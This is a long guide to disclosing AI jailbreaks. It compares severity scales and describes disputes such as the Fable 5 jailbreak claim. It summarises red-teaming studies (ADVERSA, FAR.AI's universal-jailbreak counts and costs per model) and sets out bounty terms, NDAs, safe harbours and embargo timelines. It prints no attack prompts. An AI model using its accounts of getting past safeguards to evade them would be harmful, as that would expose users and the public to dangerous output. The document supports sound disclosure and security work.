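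The Frontier Model Forum's framework is closer to Anthropic's. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* calls the two "strikingly similar" and notes that Anthropic helped found the Forum, though Tom's Hardware could not confirm that Anthropic contributed to the framework. Raters using the Forum's framework score four factors from 0 to 3, group them into severity and likelihood, and combine those two into a rating from low to critical. The Forum is taking comments on version 1.0 until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on it before then.

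| Question | Anthropic | Frontier Model Forum | CNAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the attacker gain? | Capability gain | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many things does it work on? | Breadth | Capability scope | Universality |
| How easy is it to use? | Ease of weaponisation | Ease of deployment | No separate axis |
| How long a task does it survive? | No separate axis | No separate axis | Depth |
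| How easily can people get it? | Discoverability | Ease of discovery | Diffusion |
| How do raters combine the answers? | They add the scores and may raise the result | They add the scores, with capability gain as floor and ceiling | By judgement, without a formula |
| Which harms does it cover? | Cyber | Cyber | Any |

While the student's jailbreak is still secret, it would rank differently under the Forum's framework and Anthropic's scale. Under the Forum's framework, ease of discovery is zero only if an attacker needs a great deal of computing, privileged access or specialised infrastructure. The student needed none of these, so her jailbreak would score above zero even if she told nobody. A rater using Anthropic's scale who took the secrecy into account would rank the jailbreak lower, and the ranking would rise more when she published.

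The disagreement is larger for a jailbreak that gives expert-level help with one target and took months to find. On Anthropic's scale, such a jailbreak scores 4 for capability gain but zero for both breadth and discoverability, so the total may be modest unless the raters raise it. According to Tom's Hardware, the Forum treats capability gain as a floor for the rest, which should keep the rating high. CNAS raters would see one high score and two low ones, with no formula for weighting them.

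Anthropic's raters would stop at CJS-0 for a famous old prompt that works on everything but produces only public information. The Forum's raters would also give it zero for capability gain, although the Forum stresses that zero means ordinary policies should deal with the jailbreak, not that it is harmless. On the CNAS axes, it would rank highest for universality and diffusion and lowest for unlocks, so officials could take it more seriously than either industry scale recommends.

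Depth matters for models that carry out long tasks. According to CNAS, Anthropic reported that AISI built a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer automated tasks within days. The extension makes the finding more serious on the CNAS axes. Under the other two frameworks, it would count only indirectly, because the model then does more of the attacker's work. A finder who has tried only single exchanges may therefore underestimate how serious her jailbreak is.

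Other systems leave out discoverability altogether. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a programme that pays for jailbreaks, gives a score from 0 to 10:

10 × (0.25 BV + 0.15 BM + 0.3 RT + 0.3 FD).

In 0DIN's score, BV and BM stand for how many vendors and models a jailbreak affects, RT for how well it adapts to different subjects, and FD for how dangerous its output is. If each runs from 0 to 1, a jailbreak that works on every model and every subject but produces nothing dangerous scores 7, while Anthropic would call it Informational. The score is therefore a better guide to how many companies need a warning than to how urgent the warning is.

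A score also gives little information about the product the model runs in. Kumari, in *Explained*, reports Microsoft's view that people should judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access, rather than by the jailbreak technique alone. The same technique can do more damage through an assistant that reads company records than through a plain chatbot. Anyone reporting a jailbreak to the provider should therefore state what the affected product can access.

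Neither industry scale covers chemical or biological weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want providers to work together on scales for other catastrophic risks, and suggest drawing on existing standards such as BioTIER. Until such a scale exists, someone who finds a jailbreak in these fields should not try to prove that the instructions work. It is safer to assume that they might, and to tell the provider.

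### Disputes over the grade

These scales matter more because finders and providers often disagree about severity. The provider grades reports about its own product, often by a rubric the finder can't see. Anthropic pays bounties for jailbreaks of its classifiers according to an internal rubric and its "sole criteria and discretion". Barton-Cooper and Gleave say a finding one company treats as top severity may hardly interest another. When FAR.AI, Gleave's organisation, reports a finding, companies listen but dispute its severity and set their own timetables for fixes.

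Barton-Cooper and Gleave think companies have an incentive to grade jailbreaks too low, because admitting to a universal one damages their reputation. They also cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that developers might avoid documenting risks for fear that the record would later help someone prove negligence. A high score on an internal form is such a record, so the law may add to the incentive to grade low. But finders also have reasons to exaggerate, since a severe jailbreak earns more money and attention than a trivial one, so neither side's grade alone should decide whether a finding needs advance notice.

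Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that each company publish a rubric detailed enough for a specialist to apply. A finder could appeal to an independent expert, and the company could overrule that expert only if its leaders signed off. The company would also have to count each overruling in its published statistics, so that readers could see if it constantly graded findings too low. This seems more useful than another set of axes, because people will probably disagree mostly about how a finding should score on each axis.

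Grading a jailbreak can involve several separate questions, as a public argument in June 2026 shows. A well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and posted outputs as evidence. According to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, Anthropic denied that this was a true jailbreak, which it said would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities. The company said that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs and that others contained general information from public sources. It also said it had found no evidence that anyone had beaten its strongest safeguards to obtain truly dangerous content.

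Part of the dispute is whether Fable 5 wrote those outputs, which Anthropic should be able to check in its records if it knows the account and session. A finder can prevent such disputes by keeping complete logs with the model's exact name and the times of the exchanges. VPN Central also distinguishes between getting past the model's refusal in conversation and defeating the separate classifier that blocks the most dangerous requests. Someone could do the first without the second, in which case both sides would be partly right.

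The rest of the dispute is about definitions, and Anthropic's own wording changed. Its draft scale, published weeks later, describes jailbreaks as unusual ways of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards. The scale covers jailbreaks that unblock only minor undesirable behaviour and includes a level for those that give attackers nothing new. If some of the outputs did come from Fable 5 and contained only public information, Anthropic could call the finding a CJS-0 jailbreak under the draft. That would have been more useful than denying that it was a jailbreak, because it separates whether the technique worked from whether it was dangerous.

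Outside experts can help with such disputes, but their judgement also depends on what they compare the model with. According to an account on Willison's blog, Anthropic gave Moussouris the White House report on the Fable 5 jailbreak to assess, and she said the company was not paying her. The blog also quotes the view that Anthropic could not remove the ability behind the jailbreak without making the model worse at fixing bugs. Under the draft scale, the lack of a quick fix is a reason to raise a level. But the baseline matters more here than whether Anthropic can remove the ability, because if other public models can do the same repairs, the capability gain is zero and there is little reason for alarm.

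### A paper whose author told no provider

Some authors skip the warning because they think their technique is already well known. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) used an automated attacker to pursue five harmful goals against Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. The goals included a phishing email and a fake academic abstract. He ran one conversation for each goal and model, and four of the fifteen ended in a jailbreak. He notified none of the three companies before publishing because the ways of framing the requests were, he said, widely known and documented, so he had found "no novel technical vulnerability".

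There are good reasons for this decision. Several of the goals would give an attacker little that other tools could not. The results were also weak evidence about any particular model, as Owiredu-Ashley says, because he ran each pairing only once. The judges were the same three models he was testing, so even the count of four depends on how they judged the answers. A company might have learned little from such a report. He also left the successful prompts and two of the five goals out of the paper.

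But he withheld the exact prompts because they could help people misuse the models, which undermines his reason for not notifying the companies. Prompts that useful would probably also have helped the companies test and retrain their safeguards. He also says he is releasing the attacker model, which he trained to write such prompts. The companies had at least as much reason to hear about that model as about the four jailbreaks.

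An author also cannot assume that a provider has blocked a technique because researchers have written about it. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap in Frontier AI Model* (2026) measures how much providers differ in this. FAR.AI used more than 60 documented techniques to build 1,500 attacks on each of four leading models, and counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. The attacks produced 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding one cost about $58 on Grok and $278 on Gemini, while more than $14,200 of searching found none on the other two.

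Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the models in the ADVERSA tests, was therefore still open to many documented techniques that July, months after the paper appeared. An email from Owiredu-Ashley might not have changed anything, because Google excludes jailbreaks from its programme for reporting flaws, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that Google's feedback button doesn't confirm that a report has arrived. But sending a short notice takes almost no effort, and the other two companies might have used it.

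Owiredu-Ashley sees less need for caution when a technique is already documented, but Anthropic treats publicity as a sign of greater danger, and its scale gives a public technique the full score for discoverability. Both can be right, because if attackers already have a technique, the provider needs to fix it urgently, but withholding a paper about it protects hardly anyone. The sensible course for ADVERSA was to notify the companies and publish without waiting for them, leaving out the prompts as Owiredu-Ashley did.

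### Notify and wait, notify and publish, or publish

The following questions lead to one of three decisions. The finder should answer them for each affected provider separately.

1. Does the technique make the provider's current model do something the provider means to prevent, in repeated and recorded trials? If it does not, she can publish without advance notice.
2. Does the result take an attacker beyond what existing tools and other public models offer? If a specialist who has read the answers says no, she can publish and send the provider a copy the same day. If the subject is chemical or biological weapons, she should assume that the answer is yes.
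3. Would the publication give attackers anything useful that they can't already find, such as a new technique, a working prompt or a new combination of old tricks? If so, she should notify the provider and wait. If not, she should notify it and publish.

If she is unsure of an answer, she should take the more cautious course, because she can publish later but cannot withdraw what people have already copied. The student's answers about the rival provider are clear enough. The technique still works on its model, gives attackers some help and is not public, so she should notify the rival and wait before publishing, even though the first provider has already fixed its own model.

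## Whose permission is needed, and what it covers

The student in the invented case reported her jailbreak to one company, which has fixed it, but she still can't publish without that company's consent. Someone else who found the same jailbreak without signing an agreement might not need anyone's consent. "Permission" here can mean that a provider allows people to attack its model, allows them to publish what they find, or promises not to sue them. A provider can grant any one of these without the others.

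### Permission to test

Anyone who opens an account with a provider accepts its terms of service. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, probing a model for harmful output violates the developers' usage policies. A finder who works from an ordinary account has therefore probably broken the rules before she finds anything, even if she means well. The most likely consequence is that the provider closes her account, which stops her from checking whether the fix works. The provider could in principle also sue her for breach of contract, and her paper, which records what she did and on which model, would be evidence against her.

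A provider can lift the ban for particular people and purposes. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), which concerns biological weapons, gives accepted participants free access to a version of the company's most advanced model with its current classifiers, along with a set of harmful biological questions to try on it. They may use this access only for authorised red-teaming (testing a system by attacking it). The permission doesn't obviously extend to a participant's private account or to other subjects. Someone who leaves the programme and wants to repeat her tests for the final version of a paper should ask for permission again.

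Permission may also limit how far a tester goes. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), which covers ordinary security flaws in the company's websites and systems, limits testers to the exploitation needed to prove that a flaw exists. The policy excludes adversarial testing of Anthropic's models, so this limit doesn't formally apply to someone who finds a jailbreak. She also needs more than one success, because a single success is little evidence of how reliable the technique is. She would still be wise to apply a similar limit by measuring the success rate with the least dangerous requests that show the problem.

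### Permission to publish

A finder who has signed nothing and joined no programme generally doesn't need anyone's consent to describe her own experiments. If she warns the provider and waits, she does so as a courtesy and to protect people who might otherwise be harmed. A provider that dislikes her timing can complain and may be less helpful next time, but she hasn't broken any promise about publishing.

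Anthropic also runs a public bug bounty for ordinary flaws on HackerOne, a platform that hosts such programmes for many companies. In its May 2026 rules, Anthropic asks participants not to tell the public or any third party about a flaw until they have written confirmation from the company. A participant who publishes early risks losing her reward and the protection of the company's promise not to sue. Anthropic says that it supports researchers' right to publish and only wants to coordinate the timing, but it sets no date after which a participant can publish without confirmation.

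An NDA is a contract, so breaking it is more serious. The company may be able to claim damages or ask a court to stop the publication, depending on the wording and the country whose law applies. The company can also expel the researcher from the programme. Fixing the jailbreak doesn't end the duty of confidentiality unless the contract says so. In its biology bounty, Anthropic requires participants to get express consent before disclosing any jailbreak, "even resolved ones". Participants may reveal that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but not the test questions, who else took part, or details of the classifiers and the models.

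Read literally, these terms restrict much more than the finished paper. A participant who shows a draft to her supervisor, a co-author or a conference's reviewers has disclosed the jailbreak outside the programme. She couldn't write an ordinary disclosure statement either, because even the sentence "the company fixed this jailbreak in April" reveals that the jailbreak existed. She therefore needs consent before circulating a draft, and it should cover co-authors and reviewers.

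Anthropic may use, share and publish everything participants submit, indefinitely and without further obligation to them. It could therefore publish an account of a participant's jailbreak while the participant still needed Anthropic's consent to mention it.

### A promise not to sue

In its disclosure policy, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research by people who make a good-faith effort to follow it. Anthropic alone decides whether someone has done so. Researchers must report flaws unconditionally, so one who demands payment before reporting, or threatens to publish unless paid, loses this protection. Simply naming a publication date should be safe, since Anthropic asks people to include any publication plans in their reports.

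This safe harbour has gaps for someone who finds a jailbreak. Anthropic offers it for research under a policy that excludes model testing, and promises only not to take legal action, so it could presumably still close her account. The promise doesn't bind other companies, so a rival could still act against her if she tried the technique on its model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that companies across the industry also often exclude jailbreaks from the security channels their safe harbours cover.

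A finder who relies on such a policy should save a dated copy, because Anthropic can change its policy at any time and earlier reports remain subject to the version in force when the finder made them.

### What each provider accepts

Anthropic accepts jailbreak reports in several places, and the terms depend mostly on the subject. Its disclosure policy puts jailbreaks out of scope and directs reports of them to a mailbox called "usersafety". The newer page for its public bounty also puts them out of scope but gives a different mailbox, "modelbugbounty". Anthropic asks in both places for enough detail to reproduce the problem. A finder can use the newer address and copy in the older one, but she shouldn't expect payment or assume that the safe harbour covers her.

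Anthropic also has a public form for biological threats. In *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026), it invites reports of universal jailbreaks that elicit information on such threats, and mentions no NDA or application. Barton-Cooper and Gleve write that people outside the bounty programmes have nowhere to safely report a jailbreak on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which seems too strong in Anthropic's case. But Anthropic doesn't promise a reply there, or say whether or when the finder may publish. She should check the form itself for further terms before she submits anything. The form doesn't cover narrow jailbreaks or ones about chemical weapons, so she can only report those to the mailboxes.

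Anthropic is most open about computer attacks. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced the model's return after the export-control order, along with a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks in the model. Anthropic said it was creating a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. It would start preliminary countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it had confirmed their severity.

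Anthropic's announcements don't give the programme's terms. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a jailbreak without an NDA, publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected companies. They describe the programme as unpaid, but *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), a post on the Spanish security blog El lado del mal, calls it a bug bounty. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's account is more specific and probably right, since the blogger was describing HackerOne in general when he mentioned rewards. Both accounts are second-hand, so anyone who plans to publish should check the programme's own page.

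OpenAI has a paid programme for reporting biological jailbreaks but very little for jailbreaks on other subjects. In July 2026, it turned a temporary bounty for universal biological jailbreaks into a permanent private programme (OpenAI, 2026). It doubled the top reward to $50,000 and limited the programme to GPT-5.6 and later models once the previous round ended. Participants must apply and, if accepted, sign an NDA. In the previous round, participants had to find one prompt that made the model answer five biological questions without triggering moderation. The NDA for that round covered all their prompts, the model's answers, their findings and their communications (OpenAI, *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, 2026).

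In March, OpenAI also launched a safety bounty for problems that don't count as conventional security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). It too excludes jailbreaks, such as those that only produce rude language or information that anyone could find with a search engine. OpenAI may still pay, case by case, for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and that it can fix with specific steps. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, rewards go up to $7,500 and the programme follows the rules of OpenAI's security bounty, with some additions. A finder whose jailbreak does serious damage could submit it to this programme with an explanation of the harm and a suggested fix.

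OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks from its policy on CVE numbers and refers people to "dedicated channels" without naming them. For flaws the policy covers, OpenAI asks finders to keep the details private while it works on a fix and then agrees a publication timeline with them. It generally doesn't reserve CVE numbers for flaws on its own servers, so a jailbreak of a hosted model probably wouldn't get one even if the policy covered jailbreaks.

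Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting flaws. Google directs people to tools inside its products, including a feedback button and a form for legal complaints. The form requires users to explain why an answer was unlawful in their country, and Google doesn't guarantee that it will act. Neither tool has a place to describe the jailbreak method. SpaceXAI provides an email address for reporting problems with its models. Barton-Cooper sent a report there, as the company instructs, and received only an automated reply.

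Microsoft's bounty program for its Copilot assistants has focused mainly on flaws with security consequences, such as exposing another user's data. Anyone who finds a jailbreak that only produces a harmful answer should check the program's current scope before assuming it qualifies.

| Channel | Which jailbreaks? | NDA? | When may the finder publish? | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology bounty | Universal ones on biological threats, from accepted applicants | Yes | With express consent, even after a fix | $35,000 |
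| Anthropic, public biology form | Universal ones on biological threats, from anyone | None mentioned | No terms given | None mentioned |
| Anthropic, cyber programme | Cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, from anyone | No, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave | After coordinating the timing, according to the same account | Unpaid, according to the same account |
| Anthropic, public bug bounty | Out of scope, but a mailbox accepts them | None mentioned | After written confirmation, for flaws in scope | None for jailbreaks |
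| OpenAI, biology bounty | Universal ones on biological threats, from accepted applicants | Yes | The NDA covered all findings in the previous round | $50,000 |
| OpenAI, safety bounty | Out of scope, with exceptions for direct harm | None mentioned | No terms given in the announcement | $7,500 |
| OpenAI, CVE policy | Out of scope | None mentioned | On an agreed timeline after a fix, for flaws in scope | Not a bounty |
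| Google | Excluded, apart from feedback tools in its products | None mentioned | No terms given | None |
| SpaceXAI | Excluded, but a mailbox accepts them | None mentioned | No terms given | None |
| Meta | Excluded | Not applicable | No terms given | None |

The programmes that pay most also restrict publication most. A finder who mainly wants to publish should therefore choose her reporting channel before she reports anything, because submitting the same jailbreak elsewhere won't release her from an NDA she has already agreed to.

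### Whether confidentiality should outlast the fix

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that NDAs address the serious risk of someone publishing a jailbreak before the provider has fixed it, but they object that the agreements continue long after that risk has passed. In their view, this protects companies' reputations more than it protects the public, because policymakers and users can't find out how often jailbreaks succeed or how quickly companies respond.

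They also object that the agreements don't clearly allow a finder to warn other companies. A jailbreak that works on several models is especially dangerous, yet someone who reports it to one provider under an NDA may have to keep it from the rest. Under its ordinary programmes, Anthropic promises never to restrict reports of similar flaws in other companies' services. The terms of its biology bounty include no such promise, and a participant would be unwise to assume that the general promise overrides a contract she has signed.

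Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that strict terms also drive people away. Finders can accept indefinite silence or stay outside the programmes, and many publish on the social network X instead. Katie Moussouris asks why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". On the forum Hacker News, most reactions to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty were critical, and one user with relevant interests wrote that an NDA was a lot to ask. These reactions are weak evidence of how many skilled people refuse to take part, since satisfied participants can't say much in public. But the concern is reasonable, and Anthropic has written that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious finder might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

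There are better reasons for confidentiality than protecting companies' reputations. A detailed account of a fixed jailbreak can help someone find a variant that the fix doesn't block, and a description of a classifier may show attackers what it misses. Test questions should also stay confidential, because if everyone has trained or practised on them, a provider can't use them to compare next year's model fairly with this year's. If the subject is biological weapons, a single mistaken disclosure could do far more damage than withholding one academic paper.

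These are good reasons to withhold prompts, answers, test questions and details of the defences, but much weaker reasons to hide that a jailbreak existed, how long it took to fix, or what general kind of weakness it exposed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose agreements that would keep harmful outputs and full prompts confidential but let researchers describe their work at a high level once the company had fixed the problem or a set period had passed. Researchers could also tell governments about the jailbreak and submit it to other affected companies.

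Anthropic's cyber programme is some evidence that a provider can manage without an NDA. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think that Anthropic treats cyber and biological jailbreaks differently because of outside pressure, since the US government had just forced it to withdraw Fable 5 over a cyber jailbreak. The timing fits, but differences between the two fields could also explain the policy. Software companies have decades of experience with publishing flaws, whereas biologists have no equivalent of a software patch to protect the people and places at risk. Neither explanation means that a participant must keep quiet about the existence of a biological jailbreak after the fix.

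Both writers have a stake in this argument. Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks and has had a report ignored, and Gleave's organisation tests models for developers. Their experience makes them well placed to describe the channels, but they naturally see the problems silence causes more often than any harm it prevents. Companies could answer them by publishing how often participants ask for consent, how often the companies refuse, and why.

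### What British agencies advise providers

Infosecurity Magazine reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI broadly support inviting outsiders to look for weaknesses in safeguards. In their joint post, Kate S of the Centre and Robert Kirk of AISI recommend that a company define the scope clearly, so that participants know what counts as success. The company should first do its own review and deal with the weaknesses it finds, so that outsiders aren't left to find the obvious ones. It should also make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example by giving each a unique identifier.

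Google's feedback button fails the last test because the user can't follow what happens to a report. OpenAI told participants in its GPT-5.5 biology bounty what they had to achieve, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that OpenAI and Anthropic both grade biology submissions by rubrics that finders can't see. The two companies are also vague about where to report other jailbreaks. Anthropic gives two email addresses on two pages, and OpenAI doesn't make clear what its "dedicated channels" are. A finder can make up for some of this by titling and dating her report, asking for a reference number, and keeping the reply.

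The agencies also warn companies that sorting and managing reports can take a lot of work, and that companies need good basic security first. This partly explains why companies select participants instead of letting everyone in. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want channels that stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm, which would bring in more reports, including more worthless ones. An open channel needs enough staff to read the reports, or people who submit them will get no reply from the company, as happened to Barton-Cooper with xAI.

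Kate S and Kirk say that having a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer. They leave open how public such programmes should be and what incentives participants need, so their advice doesn't settle the dispute over NDAs.

### What the law adds

In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. The department defines such research as testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to make that kind of system safer. Someone who looks for flaws to extort money from the owner doesn't qualify.

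This policy gives useful protection, but less than a law would. The department can change it, and it doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing. The definition concerns security flaws, and people could disagree about whether it covers a prompt that makes a chatbot explain something dangerous. A finder strengthens her case if she reports the jailbreak promptly, tests no more than necessary and asks for nothing in return.

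Copyright law is another possible obstacle. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. The Librarian of Congress decides on exemptions every three years, after advice from the US Copyright Office. In 2024 researchers sought an exemption for testing the trustworthiness of AI systems, including red-teaming. The Office recommended against it, largely because the obstacles they described came from the companies' control over their own platforms, not from section 1201. Researchers gained no new right, but the Office's reasoning suggests that their main problem is the contract with the provider.

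In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked companies for a legal commitment not to sue over good-faith safety research that follows accepted disclosure rules, and a technical commitment not to suspend researchers' accounts for such work. Since companies can't easily tell a researcher from a criminal by the prompts alone, the proposal would let trusted bodies such as universities vouch for people, or give suspended researchers a proper appeal.

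The technical commitment matters more in daily work, because a company can close an account in seconds and rarely has reason to sue. But criminals would pose as researchers to get the same protection, so a provider has to vet researchers before testing or review their conduct afterwards. Neither commitment would release anyone from an NDA.

HackerOne now offers companies a standard safe harbour for AI research, alongside its older one for security research. A company that adopts it authorises good-faith testing of its AI systems and promises not to take legal action over it. In the HackerOne record of Anthropic's public bounty from May 2026, the field for this protection was blank, which may only mean nobody had filled it in. A finder should look for the commitment in the programme's text, and ask the company if it isn't there.

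### A paper published with the provider's consent

Researchers have obtained a large provider's consent for a sensitive paper. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that ordinary paying customers could recover some of the hidden parameters of commercial models. For less than $20, the researchers extracted the whole final layer of two older OpenAI models. The attack wasn't a jailbreak, because it didn't make the models do anything their safeguards were meant to prevent, but it raised the same questions about permission.

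The researchers got OpenAI's approval before taking the most sensitive step, extracting the final layers. OpenAI helped confirm that the results were correct, and the researchers then deleted the data. They also told every service they knew to be vulnerable about the attack, and several others in case a variant worked there. OpenAI and Google changed their systems in response.

The researchers published the method and most of the results. They had also worked out the internal width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a newer OpenAI model, but left the number out at OpenAI's request and said so in the paper. Readers could therefore see exactly what was missing, and could judge the method by the figures the paper gave for the older models.

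OpenAI asked the researchers to remove one number and left them free to publish the rest of the finding, a much smaller restriction than the NDA in its biology bounty. The number was mainly a commercial secret, so a provider may make such a request to protect its business as well as the public. Authors can reasonably agree if the paper's argument holds without the detail and they tell readers about the omission.

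Several of the paper's authors worked at Google DeepMind and one was at OpenAI, so they presumably had little trouble reaching the right people. Most people who find a jailbreak will have less influence, and a doctoral student who writes to a general mailbox may get no answer. She can still follow their approach by asking for approval of a particular step and later agreeing on particular omissions.

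For the student in the invented case, this means sending the company the text she wants to publish instead of asking in general whether she may publish. She signed an NDA, so the request should go to the contact named in it, and it should separate the things she wants. She might write:

"I ask for your written consent to publish the attached draft, which describes the weakness in general terms and gives success rates but no prompts or answers. I also ask for consent to show the draft to my co-authors and a conference's reviewers. Separately, and more urgently, I ask for consent to send the technique to one other company whose model is affected. If you object to any passage, please tell me which one and why."

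The company may well agree to the warning more readily than to the paper, because a private report to a rival doesn't embarrass it in public. If it objects to the success rates, she can offer a range. If it refuses everything, the NDA still binds her, and she would also break it by having a friend publish the finding. Her university's legal office can check whether the agreement covers work she did before signing, or allows her to tell a government body. If she hasn't signed yet, she can ask for these exceptions first or choose a reporting channel without an NDA.

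## When to publish

A company may consent to a paper about a jailbreak it has fixed but object to the date, and a finder who has signed no agreement has to choose a date herself. She should propose one in her first report, before anyone has argued about severity or broken a promise. Seven stages have to fit into one embargo: report, acknowledgement, reproduction, fix, retest, agreed date and publication. A provider that takes six weeks to reply therefore has six weeks less to fix the problem.

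### How long to wait

Few organisations state how long they will wait before publishing a jailbreak. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, is an exception. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2026), it tells developers about serious flaws first, and generally publishes within 60 days of telling them. It waits longer only by mutual agreement, when the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem.

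The 60 days apply to what Transluce calls security vulnerabilities. Such a flaw must be reproducible, be widely agreed to be undesirable, and have a specific, feasible technical fix. It must also meaningfully help malicious people, so that concrete harm could follow soon. Most weaknesses in safeguards don't qualify. The exceptions are those that concern high-priority matters such as hacking or biological weapons, and those broad enough to be used for them, such as universal jailbreaks.

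Transluce classes most other problems, from flattery of users to hate speech, as behavioural flaws, and decides case by case whether to warn the developer. It considers whether a fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy protects the public or merely keeps customers from choosing a safer product. The student's jailbreak helps with several kinds of computer break-in, so it would probably get the 60 days. If a prompt only made a chatbot insult people, Transluce might publish it without warning anyone.

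The policy has several exceptions. Transluce may withhold details that would mainly help attackers, especially if nobody can patch the system, and it may remove personal information. It may also withhold some attack prompts to check a fix later. It may give no advance notice to a developer that has no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, or that has repeatedly retaliated against researchers. An NDA or other binding agreement can stop Transluce from following the policy at all. The 60-day period is therefore least dependable when an evaluator has privileged access, because developers often grant that access under an agreement.

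Transluce designed the policy to meet requirement 5.4 of AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. According to Transluce, the requirement is that evaluators must publish and follow a policy for disclosing the vulnerabilities they find. The 60-day period appears to be Transluce's own choice, so another evaluator could presumably meet the standard with a different one.

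Anthropic and OpenAI have published rules for disclosing flaws they find in other people's software. Anthropic aims to share details after 90 days or once a patch is out, whichever comes first. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no deadline, and the company usually publishes only with the vendor's explicit consent. But it keeps the right to publish without consent in many circumstances, including when the vendor doesn't respond or hasn't acted diligently.

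| | Transluce | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose flaws? | AI systems it evaluates | Other people's software | Other people's software |
| Usual limit | 60 days after notice | 90 days, or the patch if earlier | None |
| If the developer wants more time | By mutual agreement, given good-faith effort | 14 days on request, given progress | Open-ended |
| If nobody replies | No separate rule | It turns to an outside coordinator after 30 days, then publishes on time | It may publish without consent |
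| If attackers already use the flaw | No separate rule | 7 days, with 7 more on request | It may publish without consent |
| After a fix | No set wait | Usually 45 days before full technical details | No set wait |

OpenAI explained its choice in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025). It expects its models to find more bugs and more complicated ones, which may take longer to fix and need closer cooperation with the software's maintainers.

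The same flood of reports has led some maintainers to want less secrecy. Jeremy Stanley coordinates vulnerability reports for large open-source projects that keep a flaw private for at most 90 days. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026) described being tempted to treat any flaw found with a language model as easy for others to find, and to stop using embargoes for such flaws. In a later message, Stanley added that managing so many reports in private was leading to accidental leaks. Developers were also pasting secret reports into public chatbots for help with repairs, whereas an open report would let the whole community help.

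Stanley's colleagues had sensible replies. Under some business licences, the AI company promises not to learn from customers' prompts. New data seemed to take about six months to reach a public model, which is longer than the embargo. Searching with these models is also slow and expensive, so rediscovery is not easy. Stanley decided to keep discouraging unnecessary embargoes, without abolishing them.

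His argument for openness is weaker for a jailbreak in a hosted model, because only the provider can change the model, so volunteers can't help fix it. His worry about rediscovery does apply, especially to a technique that needs no special equipment. A finder should avoid drafting her report with another company's chatbot, because that would give the company the technique before she has decided to share it.

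For a hosted model, publishing 60 days after the report seems a reasonable default. Anthropic's 45-day wait after a software patch seems unnecessary here, since users have nothing to install. There seem to be no public figures on how long jailbreak fixes usually take, so 60 days is a judgement, and 90 may be fairer if the provider has to retrain the model. If the technique is already circulating among attackers, the finder should wait only days, as Anthropic does with software.

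### What providers practise on others

When Anthropic finds a vulnerability in another company's software, its policy lets it publish after 90 days, even if the vendor has never answered. That policy generally doesn't cover reports that outsiders make to Anthropic. People who find jailbreaks through its public or biology bounty must wait for the company's answer before they publish, however long that takes.

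OpenAI is more consistent about dates, because it commits to none when it finds a flaw and promises none to people who report flaws to it. But it may publish another company's flaw if it thinks the vendor is unlikely to act appropriately, or if the two disagree materially about severity, while participants in its own biology bounty agree to give up that choice. OpenAI also generally stays out of other companies' bug bounties, so it isn't bound by their terms.

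Providers could reply that a software vendor can usually meet a 90-day deadline, whereas a jailbreak may never be completely fixed, so a fixed deadline could lead to publication of the details while the technique still works. This is a good reason to limit what the finder publishes on that date, but not to let the provider alone decide whether the finder can ever publish. Finders can therefore cite the providers' own policies when negotiating. A finder who asks Anthropic to accept a 90-day deadline, with a 14-day extension if it is making progress, is asking only for what Anthropic considers fair to others.

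### From the report to the fix

The embargo starts when the finder sends her report. Before that, someone else should repeat the jailbreak from her notes. OpenAI has a second person review each flaw before reporting it to the vendor, and Anthropic has a human researcher confirm what its AI tools find. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Stanford CRFM, March 2025), written by a group that included evaluators and providers, proposes a standard form for AI flaw reports and a checklist for the people who write them.

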